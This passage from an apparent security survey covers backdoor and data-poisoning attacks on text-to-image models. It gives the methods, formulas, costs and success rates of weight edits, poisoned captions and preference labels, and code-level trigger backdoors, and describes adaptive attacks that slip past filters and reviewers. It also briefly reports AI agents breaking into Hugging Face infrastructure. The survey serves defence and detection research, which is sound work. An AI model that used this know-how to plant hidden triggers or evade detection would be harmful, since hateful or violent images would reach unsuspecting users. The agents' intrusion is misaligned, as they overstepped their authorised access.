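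Success rates are a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because each team chooses its own triggers, targets and judges. On SDXL, *EvilEdit*'s method worked 46% of the time in *Tuning Just Enough* and 73.2% in *LoRango*. An older attack, which uses personalisation methods such as DreamBooth to tie a trigger to a few pictures, worked on SDXL 6% of the time in *Tuning Just Enough* and 89.6% in *LoRango*. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, BadT2I reached 47.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 75.2% in *When LoRA Betrays*.

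Reported running times also vary. Wang and colleagues timed the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* at 64 seconds, while *BadBlocks* lists 3.2 hours for one pass over 20,000 samples. An individual with a rented or consumer graphics card could still run any of these attacks, so their differences in access, triggers and tested content are more informative than their running times.

| What the attacker supplies | Reported cost | What sets it off | Reported success | Unsafe images in the tests |
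|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned model (Wu and colleagues) | 5 to 50 picture-caption pairs | An ordinary prompt | Up to 81.34% resemblance to a meme; no success rate | Hateful memes; one demonstration with nudity |
| A model with a retrained denoiser (Zhai and colleagues) | From under 2 hours on four data-centre cards | An invisible character or a fixed opening phrase | Up to 73% for objects and 98.8% for a patch | None |
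| A model with a partly retrained denoiser (*BadBlocks*) | 1.4 hours per pass over 20,000 samples | A secret character, a phrase or a word | Over 99.8% for a fixed picture | No separate results |
| A model with edited cross-attention (Wang and colleagues) | About 1 second and no training pictures | An everyday word or phrase | 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5; 46% to 73.2% on SDXL in other teams' tests | Guns, without a success rate |
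| One text encoder (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | Under 2 minutes | A lookalike character, an emoji or a word | 98.4% in Wang and colleagues' test | None |
| One to three text encoders (Chen and colleagues, *Tuning Just Enough*) | 6.3 to 11.4 million trained weights | A lookalike character | 77% to 100%, depending on the goal | A war scene among mostly harmless targets |
| One adapter (*When LoRA Betrays*) | 28 million trained weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | An everyday phrase | 99.8% for objects | Six kinds, at 75.1% to 88.1% |
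| Two adapters (*LoRango*) | 8.2 to 12.8 million weights for the pair | Loading both, with any prompt | 97.9% to 98.7% | Six kinds, at 80% or more in 17 of 24 combinations, with little detail on the method |

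## Access without the weights: training images, preference labels and model code

In all of those attacks, the victim runs weights that the attacker has changed. An attacker who can't arrange that may still be able to slip images into another developer's training data, influence the human judgements that developers use to refine a model, or alter the code that runs it. Researchers have used each of these routes to change what a prompt produces, but rarely to produce hateful, sexual or violent images.

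### Planting pictures in training data

Getting a picture into a large training set can be cheap. Datasets such as LAION-400M list web addresses and captions instead of storing the pictures, so anyone who buys an expired domain can choose the picture paired with the old caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found suitable domains for sale for a total of $1,000. Poisoning 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed how a model classified a chosen image 60% of the time.

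That model only recognised images. Changing what a generator produces for a common word should take more poisoned images, because a few memes have little effect among thousands of ordinary pictures with the same caption.

Even large datasets contain few pictures of most subjects, and *Nightshade* (Shan et al., 2023) exploits this. The attacker has to outweigh only the pictures of one subject, not the whole dataset, so the concept "kippah" should be easier to corrupt than "cat". Shan and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 plainly mislabelled pictures could corrupt a concept such as "dog".

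The full method from Shan and colleagues needed only about 100 pictures and kept the captions correct. It makes small changes to the pixels of a dog picture until the model's image encoder produces nearly the same output as it would for a cat. A person who checks the pair sees a dog with an accurate caption, but the model learns to draw a cat when prompted for a dog. Shan and colleagues proposed the method as a way for artists to deter developers who collect their work without permission. They did not aim to produce unsafe images, and their tests swapped harmless subjects and styles.

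### Making the captioner write the wrong caption

Plain mislabelling often no longer works, because many developers discard the captions they find online. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who tied memes to cats.) Since OpenAI described DALL·E 3 in 2023, every surveyed model with documented training data has used captions from a vision-language model, which describes each picture. Such a captioner would replace "a photo of a cat" beside a meme with a description of the meme.

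Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues therefore attack the captioner. Suppose that the attacker wants a model to draw statues when people ask for cats. The attacker takes a picture of a statue, x_r, and an ordinary picture of a cat, x_t, and looks for a small pixel change δ:

minimise Dist(φ(x_r + δ), φ(x_t)), with |δ| < ε

Here φ is the captioner's image encoder, Dist measures the distance between two sets of features, and ε limits the change to 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. People still see a statue, but the captioner describes a cat. The resulting image-caption pair has the same effect as one with a deliberately false caption.

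The attack worked on 71% to 73% of pictures from one dataset and 89% to 93% from another, across three open captioners. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures that the captioner had mislabelled. With 25 such pictures per subject, the model failed to draw the requested subject 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. With 125 per subject, it failed 95% of the time. Fine-tuning on the same 125 pictures gave failure rates of 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX.

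These rates count any image that a classifier didn't recognise as the requested subject, so they don't measure how often the attacker's chosen subject appeared, though the researchers report that it often did. The number of pictures also understates the attack's scale, because the researchers poisoned 25 subjects at once and the 3,125 altered pictures made up a quarter of the fine-tuning data. When they trained a model from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, they used 500 altered ones per subject, or 2.5% of the data in total, and the failure rate was 97%.

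Training FLUX on mislabelled pictures, with no pixel changes and no captioner to correct the labels, produced a 100% failure rate. This is more direct evidence than the logo experiments that a transformer can unlearn the meaning of an ordinary word. However, the subjects were harmless, and the attack used 125 pairs per subject, more than Wu and colleagues needed for their memes.

An attacker who knows which captioner the developer uses can often download it, because most documented models since 2023 used a public one. For closed captioners, the researchers optimised the pixel changes against eight open image encoders at once. Google's commercial captioner then mislabelled 45% of the pictures and Microsoft's mislabelled 42%. An attacker can test pictures for $0.60 to $1.50 per 1,000 captions and submit only those that fool the captioner. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the requested subject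 73% of the time after training on the pictures that fooled Google's captioner, and 82% of the time after training on those that fooled Microsoft's. The researchers reported the weakness to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

An attacker who knows about a developer's defences can adapt to them. The researchers tested this on the four pairs of subjects that were easiest to mislabel. Compressing each picture before captioning it cut the mislabelling rate to zero, but the rate was 89% when they included compression in the optimisation. A filter that compares pictures with their captions removed every poisoned pair, along with 5% of the clean ones, but it caught only 6% of the pairs from an adapted attack. A stronger cleaning method cut mislabelling to 1.7%, but it degraded the captions so much that a developer would discard over a quarter of the dataset. It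 also took more than 26 days to process 50,000 pictures on one graphics card.

These tests only swapped one harmless subject for another. The method does not depend on the subject, so a hateful meme could presumably take the statue's place. But the attacker would then have to upload a picture that still looks like a hateful meme, and a developer who screens training data might remove it. Screening would not catch every case, because image classifiers miss many such memes.

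### Logos that nobody asked for

Jang and colleagues hid logos in training pictures so that a model trained on them would include the logo in its images whatever the prompt. Their software finds a place where a logo would look natural, such as a bag or a shirt, and blends it in there. The attacker then shares the edited pictures as a high-quality dataset, and someone else uses them to fine-tune a model.

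The share of the dataset an attacker must alter depends on whether the logo should appear everywhere or only with a particular subject. The table gives the percentage of images SDXL generated that contained the logo, averaged over several logos. The first two result columns come from a general dataset and a set of tarot cards, respectively. For the last column, the researchers put the logo only on pictures of backpacks in the general dataset.

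| Training pictures altered | Any prompt, general set | Any prompt, tarot set | Prompts for a backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not reported | Not reported | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not reported | Not reported | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not reported | Not reported | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.25% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% | Not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.68% | Not reported |

An attacker who wants the logo to appear for every prompt has to supply most of the dataset. Tying the logo to one subject, such as backpacks, takes far fewer pictures, because the altered pictures compete mainly with other pictures of that subject. A stock phrase that asks for high image quality worked almost as well as "backpack", with a logo rate of 45.5% when 5% of the dataset was altered. People add such phrases to all kinds of prompts, so an attacker could reach many users without altering most of the data.

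Reviewers rarely noticed the logos in the training pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that interprets images, rejected the altered pictures about as often as untouched ones. It detected the repetition when the researchers showed it several pictures at once and asked about the set. Checking pictures one by one therefore misses the most useful evidence, the repeated appearance of the same unexplained mark.

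When the researchers trained a second model on the poisoned model's images, the second model also produced the logo. It did so more often when the poisoned model had a higher logo rate.

Jang and colleagues mention hate symbols as a possible use but tested only logos and a toy. A small hate symbol could probably spread the same way, but a reviewer who overlooks an unfamiliar company's logo might still recognise a swastika, and so might the user who receives the image. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by hiding a nearly invisible logo that a later editing model makes visible, but the attacker must control the image generator or the service.

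### Corrupting the comparisons that teach a model taste

After training a model on captioned pictures, many developers tune it to human taste. People see two images for the same prompt and choose the better one, and thousands of these choices guide further training. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 14 image generators and found that every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had gone through this stage. The paper's attack, BadReward, corrupts the comparisons.

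In the usual arrangement, the choices first train a reward model, which gives an image x a score r(p, x) for a prompt p. If people preferred image x_w to image x_l, the error is

loss = −log σ(r(p, x_w) − r(p, x_l))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error falls as the preferred image's score rises above the other's. If the poisoned comparisons favour bloody pictures for prompts about a traffic accident, the reward model learns to score blood highly for those prompts.

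The image generator then draws a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores them. The training software converts each score into an advantage:

advantage_i = (r_i − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely. If one image in a group contains blood, it scores above the group's average, and the generator becomes slightly more likely to draw blood next time. Later groups then contain more bloody images for the reward model to score highly, so a small bias can grow even though the generator never trains on the attacker's pictures.

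Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator to make the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely. Poisoned comparisons then affect the generator directly, without the feedback loop.

#### What the attacker must know

An attacker who can add falsely labeled comparisons doesn't need to know the internals of either model. Most of Duan and colleagues' results on finished generators come from a harder setting, in which the attacker submits pairs of images and honest annotators choose between them. Each pair contains a good picture that fits the prompt and a worse one. The attacker slightly alters the good picture's pixels so that people see an accident without blood but an image encoder detects features of a bloody one. Annotators choose the altered picture because it is better, and their choice also rewards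 the hidden features.

This requires the weights of the reward model's encoder, which is often a public network such as CLIP. With DPO, the attacker needs the image generator's own image encoder. The attacker must also be able to submit pictures to the annotation project. Duan and colleagues assume this ability but don't demonstrate it.

A test with human annotators supports the rest of the plan. The majority of three annotators chose the altered picture in 91.67% of 120 pairs and flagged 0.83% as anomalous. Statistical checks did little better, with none of six detectors finding more than 7% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones.

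#### Blood in traffic accidents

The researchers poisoned 2% of the comparisons, which would be about 900 in a set the size of theirs. A reward model built on CLIP scored the bloody picture of an accident higher in 25.8% of test pairs before the attack and in 97.6% afterwards. The generators also changed, and the table shows how often blood appeared in their images for accident prompts that didn't mention it. It includes *Nightshade*, which the researchers ran for comparison.

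| Model | Before | BadReward with a reward model | BadReward with DPO | *Nightshade* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3.13% | 60.94% | 51.56% | 43.75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4.69% | 92.58% | 40.63% | 84.38% |

Poisoned training images and poisoned preference comparisons can both make an ordinary phrase produce more violent images, although *Nightshade* had a different purpose. Adding blood is a small change, however, because some pictures of accidents already include it. The other five goals were stereotypes or harmless changes, such as bald chief executives and strawberries for "fruit", with success rates of up to 96.88%.

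One failure suggests that poisoning preference labels is badly suited to producing hateful memes. Duan and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat anime style, which the unmodified model did in none of 256 images. The attack produced the style in only 1.95% of images with a reward model and 15.62% with DPO. A reward can strengthen only what the generator already draws sometimes, so it wouldn't work if the model never draws an antisemitic caricature for "a photo of a cat". DPO doesn't require the generator to produce the image first, but it also seems to depend on what the generator can already draw.

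Honestly labeled comparisons can also weaken earlier poisoning. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump for prompts about a joker, then tuned it with a clean reward model, and the attack steadily weakened. But the clean training used many joker prompts, and a developer who doesn't know which word an attacker has targeted may not include it in the training prompts.

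### A few lines in the model's code

A downloaded model may come with program code as well as weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* leaves the learned weights alone and changes the code of the text encoder. The encoder processes a prompt in layers, and the altered code adds a fixed vector after one of them:

φ̃_i(x) = φ_i(x) + s T(x)

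Here x is the prompt as a sequence of tokens, φ_i(x) is the encoder's internal state after layer i, and φ̃_i(x) is the altered state. T(x) is 1 if the prompt contains a token the attacker chose and 0 otherwise. The vector s points towards the attacker's content. To calculate it, the researchers subtracted the encoder's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on matching prompts that described nudity or violence, then multiplied the result by a number that sets the attack's strength.

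Without the token, T(x) is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original. The attack therefore has no side effects on other prompts, unlike attacks that fine-tune or edit the weights, and an FID test on ordinary captions would show no change. Further fine-tuning doesn't affect the check for the token, because the check has no learned weights.

The researchers tested 10,481 harmless COCO captions with and without the trigger. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, judged the images.

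| Model | Nudity without the trigger | Nudity with it | Violence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| FLUX | 0.8% | 90.5% | 91.4% |

Without the trigger, InstructBLIP found violence in at most 0.1% of images. The two newer models use a T5 text encoder alongside CLIP, which the researchers suggest may strengthen the effect. Of the attacks here that do not alter the weights, this one has the strongest evidence of producing unsafe images. Its weakness is that users rarely type the trigger, a lookalike Cyrillic letter.

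The same paper used common words as triggers in other tasks. The word "image" made models that answer questions about pictures refuse harmless requests 98.7% to 100% of the time, and "car" made them name the wrong brand almost every time. An everyday word would probably work in an image generator too, since the code only compares tokens, but the researchers didn't test this. Such a trigger would be much easier to discover, because every prompt with that word would change.

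#### Would anyone notice?

To test whether people can spot the altered code, the researchers recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students. Each received a clean and an altered file for each of two models and had 15 minutes to say which version of each they preferred. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of a file. Eight of the 14 preferred the altered version for one model and ten for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes, and one person found it in one of the two models.

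The participants didn't have to search a whole repository for the right file, as a real auditor would, but they had only five minutes, which is short for a security review. A line-by-line comparison with a trusted original would locate the change, although someone would still have to recognise what it does. The study shows that casual reading is a poor safeguard, but 14 people are too few to estimate how often a careful audit would fail.

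The researchers also built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. It measures how similar the model's internal state is from one layer to the next, learns the usual pattern from clean inputs, and flags inputs that depart from it. When BLIP retrieved pictures for text queries, the detector caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, it caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones.

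For image generation, they added the vector at a late layer of the text encoder but didn't test the detector, so these rates may not carry over. They also note that an attacker could spread the change over several layers to make it less conspicuous. If the trigger were a common word, the defender's supposedly clean examples might already contain it, and the detector could learn the backdoor's effect as normal behaviour.

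### What the attacker gives up without the weights

The routes differ most in how precisely the attacker can choose the result, how much the attack costs and how sure the attacker can be that it will work.

| Route | Precision | Cost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the weights | Any prompt and any picture, with side effects to repair | As few as 5 to 50 pairs, or a short edit | The attacker can test the finished model |
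| Training pictures | One subject, or a mark on many images | From about 100 pictures per subject to most of a small dataset | Depends on the developer's filters, captioner and other data |
| Preference comparisons | A detail that the model already draws sometimes | About 2% of the comparisons, and access to the annotation project | Depends on the reward model and the generator's abilities |
| Model code | Exact control over when it activates, but only a general push towards a theme | A few lines of code and a small set of prompts | The attacker can test it, but the victim must run the code |

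Control of the weights remains the most reliable way to tie a particular meme to a particular prompt. Wu and colleagues could inspect their model's images and repair the side effects they found. Someone who poisons a dataset or a set of preference comparisons usually can't, because the developer trains the model later, with data the attacker hasn't seen. Altered code can be as reliable as altered weights, but it also requires the victim to accept a model package from the attacker, so it does little for an attacker who can't supply one.

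Poisoned training images and preference labels could reach a company that builds its own model, keeps the weights private and would never install a stranger's model, as long as it collects images from the web or preferences from the public. This advantage may outweigh the uncertainty of these attacks.

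## How a modified model reaches the people who use it

Altered weights do no harm until someone deploys them, and Wu and colleagues give two reasons a service owner might do so. Training a text-to-image model is expensive, so many owners download a trained one from a public hub such as Hugging Face. Others lack the expertise to train or adapt a model, so they pay an outside contractor to do it.

### What the hub, the contractor and the owner check

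Anyone can open an account on a hub and upload a model. The hub scans the files for malicious code and acts on reports of models that break its rules. Someone choosing a model sees a download count and the description and sample images that the uploader chose. If they test the model before using it, they will probably try general prompts, which a stealthily poisoned model answers normally.

A contractor is easier to hold responsible because the owner knows who it is and has a contract with it. But the contractor also knows what the owner expects from the model, and perhaps how the owner will test it. Wu and colleagues point out that a malicious contractor could plant the harmful behaviour during fine-tuning while preserving the FID and the expected outputs. If the owner asked for the training data, the contractor could leave out the poisoned pairs. Wu and colleagues present both routes as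 scenarios and don't measure how often either would succeed.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, provide some evidence on what developers check when they use models from a hub. They traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged, for example because loading them could run malicious code. They found 3,757 of these models in 5,040 public GitHub projects and 657 in web apps hosted by Hugging Face. They also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from, and some developers had turned on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

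These numbers make the danger look somewhat greater than it is, because the most-referenced model is a small test model from Hugging Face itself. A search for recurring patterns can also miss a check that only one or two developers wrote, and few of the projects involved image generators. Still, developers who use a model despite a public warning are unlikely to look for a fault that nobody has reported.

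### PoisonGPT

Wu and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a language model from 2023, as a real-world incident. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, made it. They took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed a single fact, so that its answer to who first set foot on the moon became Yuri Gagarin. They used an editing method called ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix. *EvilEdit* makes a similar change in an image generator when the trigger is a single vector.

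They uploaded the model under the account name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the change is hard to detect, because a test of toxic language has little to do with the moon landing. But most general benchmarks would miss a single altered fact for the same reason.

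PoisonGPT showed that a hub would host such a model, but it didn't show that anyone would deploy it by mistake. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh thought they probably knew about the alteration and wanted to study it. The model's page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI, though it didn't mention the false fact. Mithril also used the demonstration to advertise its product for certifying where models come from.

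Impersonation has since worked on a much larger scale. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that reused the original's text almost word for word. It became one of the hub's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 recorded downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The number of victims may be far smaller, because download counts can include automated and repeated downloads. The harm came from an accompanying program that installed data-stealing malware, but someone could disguise an altered image model in the same way.

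### What circulates on the hubs

In *Monet* (September 2026), Wang, Xu and Lin surveyed eight hubs for image models whose descriptions advertise content that hub policies prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 22,806 were adapters and 1,141 were complete models. About three quarters advertised sexual content.

The total counts every version of a model separately, as well as every copy on another hub. It also includes a model if at least one of seven hubs restricts its content, even if the hub that hosts it doesn't. The largest group is models for sexualised poses, which only three of the seven hubs restrict.

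The survey shows most clearly that these models spread easily and are hard to withdraw. The hubs themselves had copied 40.76% of the entries from other platforms. One hub, CivArchive, consists entirely of such copies and publishes no content policy. Of its 8,318 entries in the survey, 997 (11.99%, or about 4% of all the models surveyed) were still available after Civitai, the hub they came from, had banned them.

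CivArchive often links to files that a small group of users has stored on Hugging Face. Wang, Xu and Lin traced these files to 942 repositories, 80.47% of which had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and users can find little to report in an unlabelled file. If somebody discovered that a popular adapter was poisoned, removing the original would leave such copies in circulation, and people who had them might not recognise them as the same adapter.

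Some users never handle the model files. Two companies offered 3,930 of the surveyed models through online interfaces, where a customer sends a prompt and receives an image. These customers depend entirely on whatever checks the company made.

The models in the survey openly advertise what they do, so none of this is evidence of covert poisoning. Only one model fell into the category of hate, harassment and extremism. Wang, Xu and Lin classified models by their descriptions and acknowledge that they could miss a model that conceals its purpose, so their total can't be used to estimate how many altered models are in circulation.

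The survey also found "triggers" in 77.19% of the entries. These are words that the developer publishes so that users can activate the advertised style or character, not backdoors. But they make it normal for an adapter to respond strongly to particular words, which could help hide an adapter like the one in *When LoRA Betrays*. The popularity of adapters would also suit an attack that needs two of them, as in *LoRango*.

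### Several attackers in one model

A model on a hub is often the work of several people. One person fine-tunes it, another merges an adapter into it, and a third uploads the result under a new name. Any of them could add a backdoor without knowing about the others.

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight attackers who altered the same model in turn. Each backdoor combined a rare trigger word with an ordinary subject. In one example, a prompt for sunglasses produced an image of a sandwich when it contained the trigger. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where CLIP was used to judge the images. The unmodified model drew 95.9% of ordinary prompts correctly and had an FID of 18.7.

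| Method used by all eight attackers | Attack success, 50 backdoors | Attack success, 500 backdoors | Ordinary prompts drawn correctly, 500 backdoors | FID, 500 backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EvilEdit* | 75.2% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 80.92 |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 73.6% | 62.2% | 79.2% | 22.47 |
| *Nightshade* | 82.2% | 90.8% | 56.7% | 21.57 |
| Hydra, the new method | 96.2% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 20.11 |

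With the older methods, the backdoors interfered with one another or damaged ordinary images because they all changed the same weights. *EvilEdit* worked well with five backdoors in its own tests but failed with hundreds. *Nightshade* kept a fairly low FID even though the model drew only 56.7% of ordinary prompts correctly, another sign that FID alone can miss serious damage.

Hydra reduces the interference by choosing its trigger words carefully. It searches a list of rare words and gives each candidate t a score:

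score(t) = a × alignment − b × drift − c × concentration − d × interference

Alignment measures how far the word moves the prompt's embedding towards the attacker's target. The other terms penalise a large shift away from the original prompt, triggered prompts that cluster too tightly, and effects on other subjects. The weights a to d balance the terms. Hydra then trains the text encoder to keep the triggers apart before it fine-tunes the denoiser. The training data also pairs ordinary captions containing a trigger word with correct pictures, so that the word has no effect without its assigned subject.

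The backdoors also survived later changes fairly well. When five other attack methods followed Hydra in the same model, Hydra's success rate, as judged by humans, fell from 98.8% to 89.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoors gradually, and adapter-based fine-tuning weakened them less than retraining all the weights. A service owner who removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that the model is clean or count on further training to remove any others.

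The simulation was more orderly than a real hub because the attackers never chose the same combination of subject and target. It also used rare triggers and harmless swaps. If several people used Wu and colleagues' method to tie ordinary prompts to memes, the side effects would probably add up and make the tampering easier to notice.

### Confirmed cases

A brief search of the web and the news found no confirmed case of a covertly altered image model in circulation. This is only weak evidence that such models are rare, because a stealthy attack gives people little to report and the hubs' scanners look for malicious code. But a model that regularly showed many people recognisable hate symbols would probably attract complaints.

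The confirmed incidents involve malicious code. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found a Hugging Face repository whose files had the usual names for LoRA adapters. Loading them ran commands that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it when Ali reported it. This attack harmed whoever loaded the files and did not involve the images a model generates.

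An intruder with enough access to the hub could also replace the files of a publisher that people trust. AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* that month, the company reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models.

### Scans, safe formats, checksums and signatures

Hubs and publishers can protect model files in several ways, but these protections check the file's contents or origin, not the images the model generates.

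**File scanning** looks for dangerous code. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when the file loads. Scanners search for suspicious commands, but can miss even obvious malware. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file that contained no model, only code that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and every scanner on Hugging Face had either passed it or not yet finished checking it.

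**Safe file formats**, of which safetensors is the best known, remove this risk by storing only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. Adoption is uneven. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 24 models that developers had fine-tuned from one popular flagged model, and only four had switched to safetensors. These formats don't keep out poisoned models, because poisoned weights are also ordinary numbers. A model that draws a meme for "a photo of a cat" can be stored in a valid safetensors file.

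**Checksums** show whether a file has changed. A hash function H turns the file into a short digest, and changing even one weight gives a different digest. The user calculates the digest of the downloaded file and compares it with the published one:

H(downloaded file) = H(published file)

This check detects a damaged download or a file that someone replaced along the way. If the attacker is the publisher, both values being compared come from the poisoned file, so the check passes.

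**Model signing** also identifies the publisher. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signing software calculates the model's digest and signs it with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the signing key approved exactly this file. If EleutherAI had signed its models, users who checked for its signature would have rejected PoisonGPT. Signing would also help investigators trace a harmful model to its source. But a malicious contractor can sign a poisoned model, and the owner would expect to see the contractor's signature.

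Signing helps only if publishers sign every file that matters and someone verifies the signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. Recipients still have to check signatures manually, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some of the files, such as the weights. An attacker could then change the unsigned program code, which is all that the code-based backdoor described earlier requires.

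A stricter check is to rebuild the model from its stated inputs and compare the result with the published file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined this for language models that third parties had compressed to run on smaller computers. None of 198 popular repositories recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. But for four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

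Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce than compression. Huynh and Hardouin argue that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to retrain a model to identical weights, so an owner can't easily check a contractor's work by repeating the training. Even an exact rebuild confirms only that the publisher performed the stated steps. If the original weights were poisoned, the rebuilt model will be too.

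## Detecting a modified model and limiting the harm

Signatures and file scans don't show what images a model generates, so a service owner has to check the model's images or internal activity. The owner can do this before deploying the model, while it processes a user's prompt, or after it generates an image.

### How many prompts a test needs

Take the earlier example of a poisoned model that returns a harmful image for one ordinary prompt in 10,000. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. An owner who tests n randomly chosen prompts misses the attack with probability

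P(miss) = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful image, a test with 2,000 prompts, as in Wu and colleagues' FID test, has about an 82% chance (0.9999^2000) of producing none. A 95% chance of generating at least one takes about 30,000 prompts, and someone still has to recognise the image as harmful. If the owner relies on a classifier that recognises only 44.19% of hateful memes, as the one from *Unsafe Diffusion* did, the test needs about 68,000 prompts. If the owner misses the attack and the service produces a million images a day, about 100 of them will be harmful.

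In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed about 14 seconds to generate an image on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 30,000 images take about five days and 68,000 take about eleven. If the classifier also flags 1% of ordinary images, a reviewer of the larger set has to find about three hateful memes among 680 false alarms, which takes about an hour at five seconds per image. Such a test is practical for a company, provided that the reviewer knows the symbol. Detecting an attack on one prompt in a million would require about three million prompts, which would take more than a year on the same card.

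### Testing related subjects and comparing with a trusted copy

Random prompts mostly cover popular subjects, while an attacker who wants to hurt a particular community may choose a rare one. An owner can instead test a list of perhaps 2,000 subjects connected with religions, ethnic groups and nationalities, such as clothing, food, festivals and places of worship. If "kippah" is on the list, it gets tested however rarely users ask for one. One wording per subject may be enough against an attack like Wu and colleagues', which still worked when they changed the template or added an adjective. The owner should still generate several images for each subject. If the targeted prompt returns the meme half the time, a set of five images will lack it only about 3% of the time.

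Testing related subjects together also helps detect the attack through its side effects on other prompts. If the damage reaches ten prompts, each as common as the targeted one, then one in 1,000 prompts is affected, and a test of 2,000 random prompts misses the attack about 14% of the time instead of 82%. A reviewer who sees the images for "kippah", "skullcap" and "hat" side by side may also notice the same odd face recurring, even without knowing what it means.

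A careful attacker can weaken this advantage by repairing the side effects. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding one ordinary dog picture to the training set made the model's images of dogs, airplanes and trucks look normal again. Testing related subjects is therefore most likely to expose an attacker who didn't repair the side effects or repaired the wrong ones.

An owner who has a trusted copy of the original model can give it and the suspect model the same prompt and starting noise, then review the pairs of images that differ most. This can expose a meme that no classifier recognises, so the number of prompts required in the example might fall from 68,000 back towards 30,000. The owner still has to try an affected prompt, however. The comparison also produces false alarms if the supplier fine-tuned the model for a legitimate purpose, because that changes images too.

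Comparing the weights with the original model's shows which components changed. If the text encoder is identical, the owner can rule out an attack on its weights. But a list of altered weights in the denoiser doesn't show which prompts they affect. Semantic probing can check many phrases faster than generating images can, but it only detects changes in how the model represents those phrases. Neither method checks the program code, which someone has to compare separately.

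If the trusted original does everything the service needs, the owner can deploy it, after checking its signature if the publisher provides one. The problem is harder when the owner wants a model for its fine-tuning. The owner could then run both models on a small sample of live requests. At a million requests a day, a 1% sample would include about one affected prompt daily, giving the owner a 95% chance of finding the attack within three days. By then, about 300 harmful images would have reached users.

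### Looking for a trigger in the attention maps

A detector that runs during generation checks every user prompt, so it doesn't depend on a list of test prompts. Most of these detectors look for backdoors with a trigger, and they rely on triggered prompts making the model behave differently from ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues' attack is hard for them to detect because "a photo of a cat" is itself an ordinary prompt.

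*T2IShield*, an early detector from 2024, uses the denoiser's cross-attention to map how strongly each region of the image draws on each word. In a normal image of a cat on a sofa, the maps for "cat" and "sofa" each highlight the matching object. When a trigger replaces the whole picture, the other words' maps tend to take on the shape of the trigger's map, which the researchers call assimilation.

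Their simpler test averages each word's map over 50 denoising steps and measures how far the maps differ from one another:

F = (1/L) Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

Here M_i is the map for the i-th token, M̄ is the mean of the maps, and L is the number of tokens. If F falls below a threshold, the maps are too similar and the detector flags the prompt. A more detailed test measures how the maps vary together and feeds the result to a classifier, which the researchers trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. Either test adds only about a hundredth of a second per prompt.

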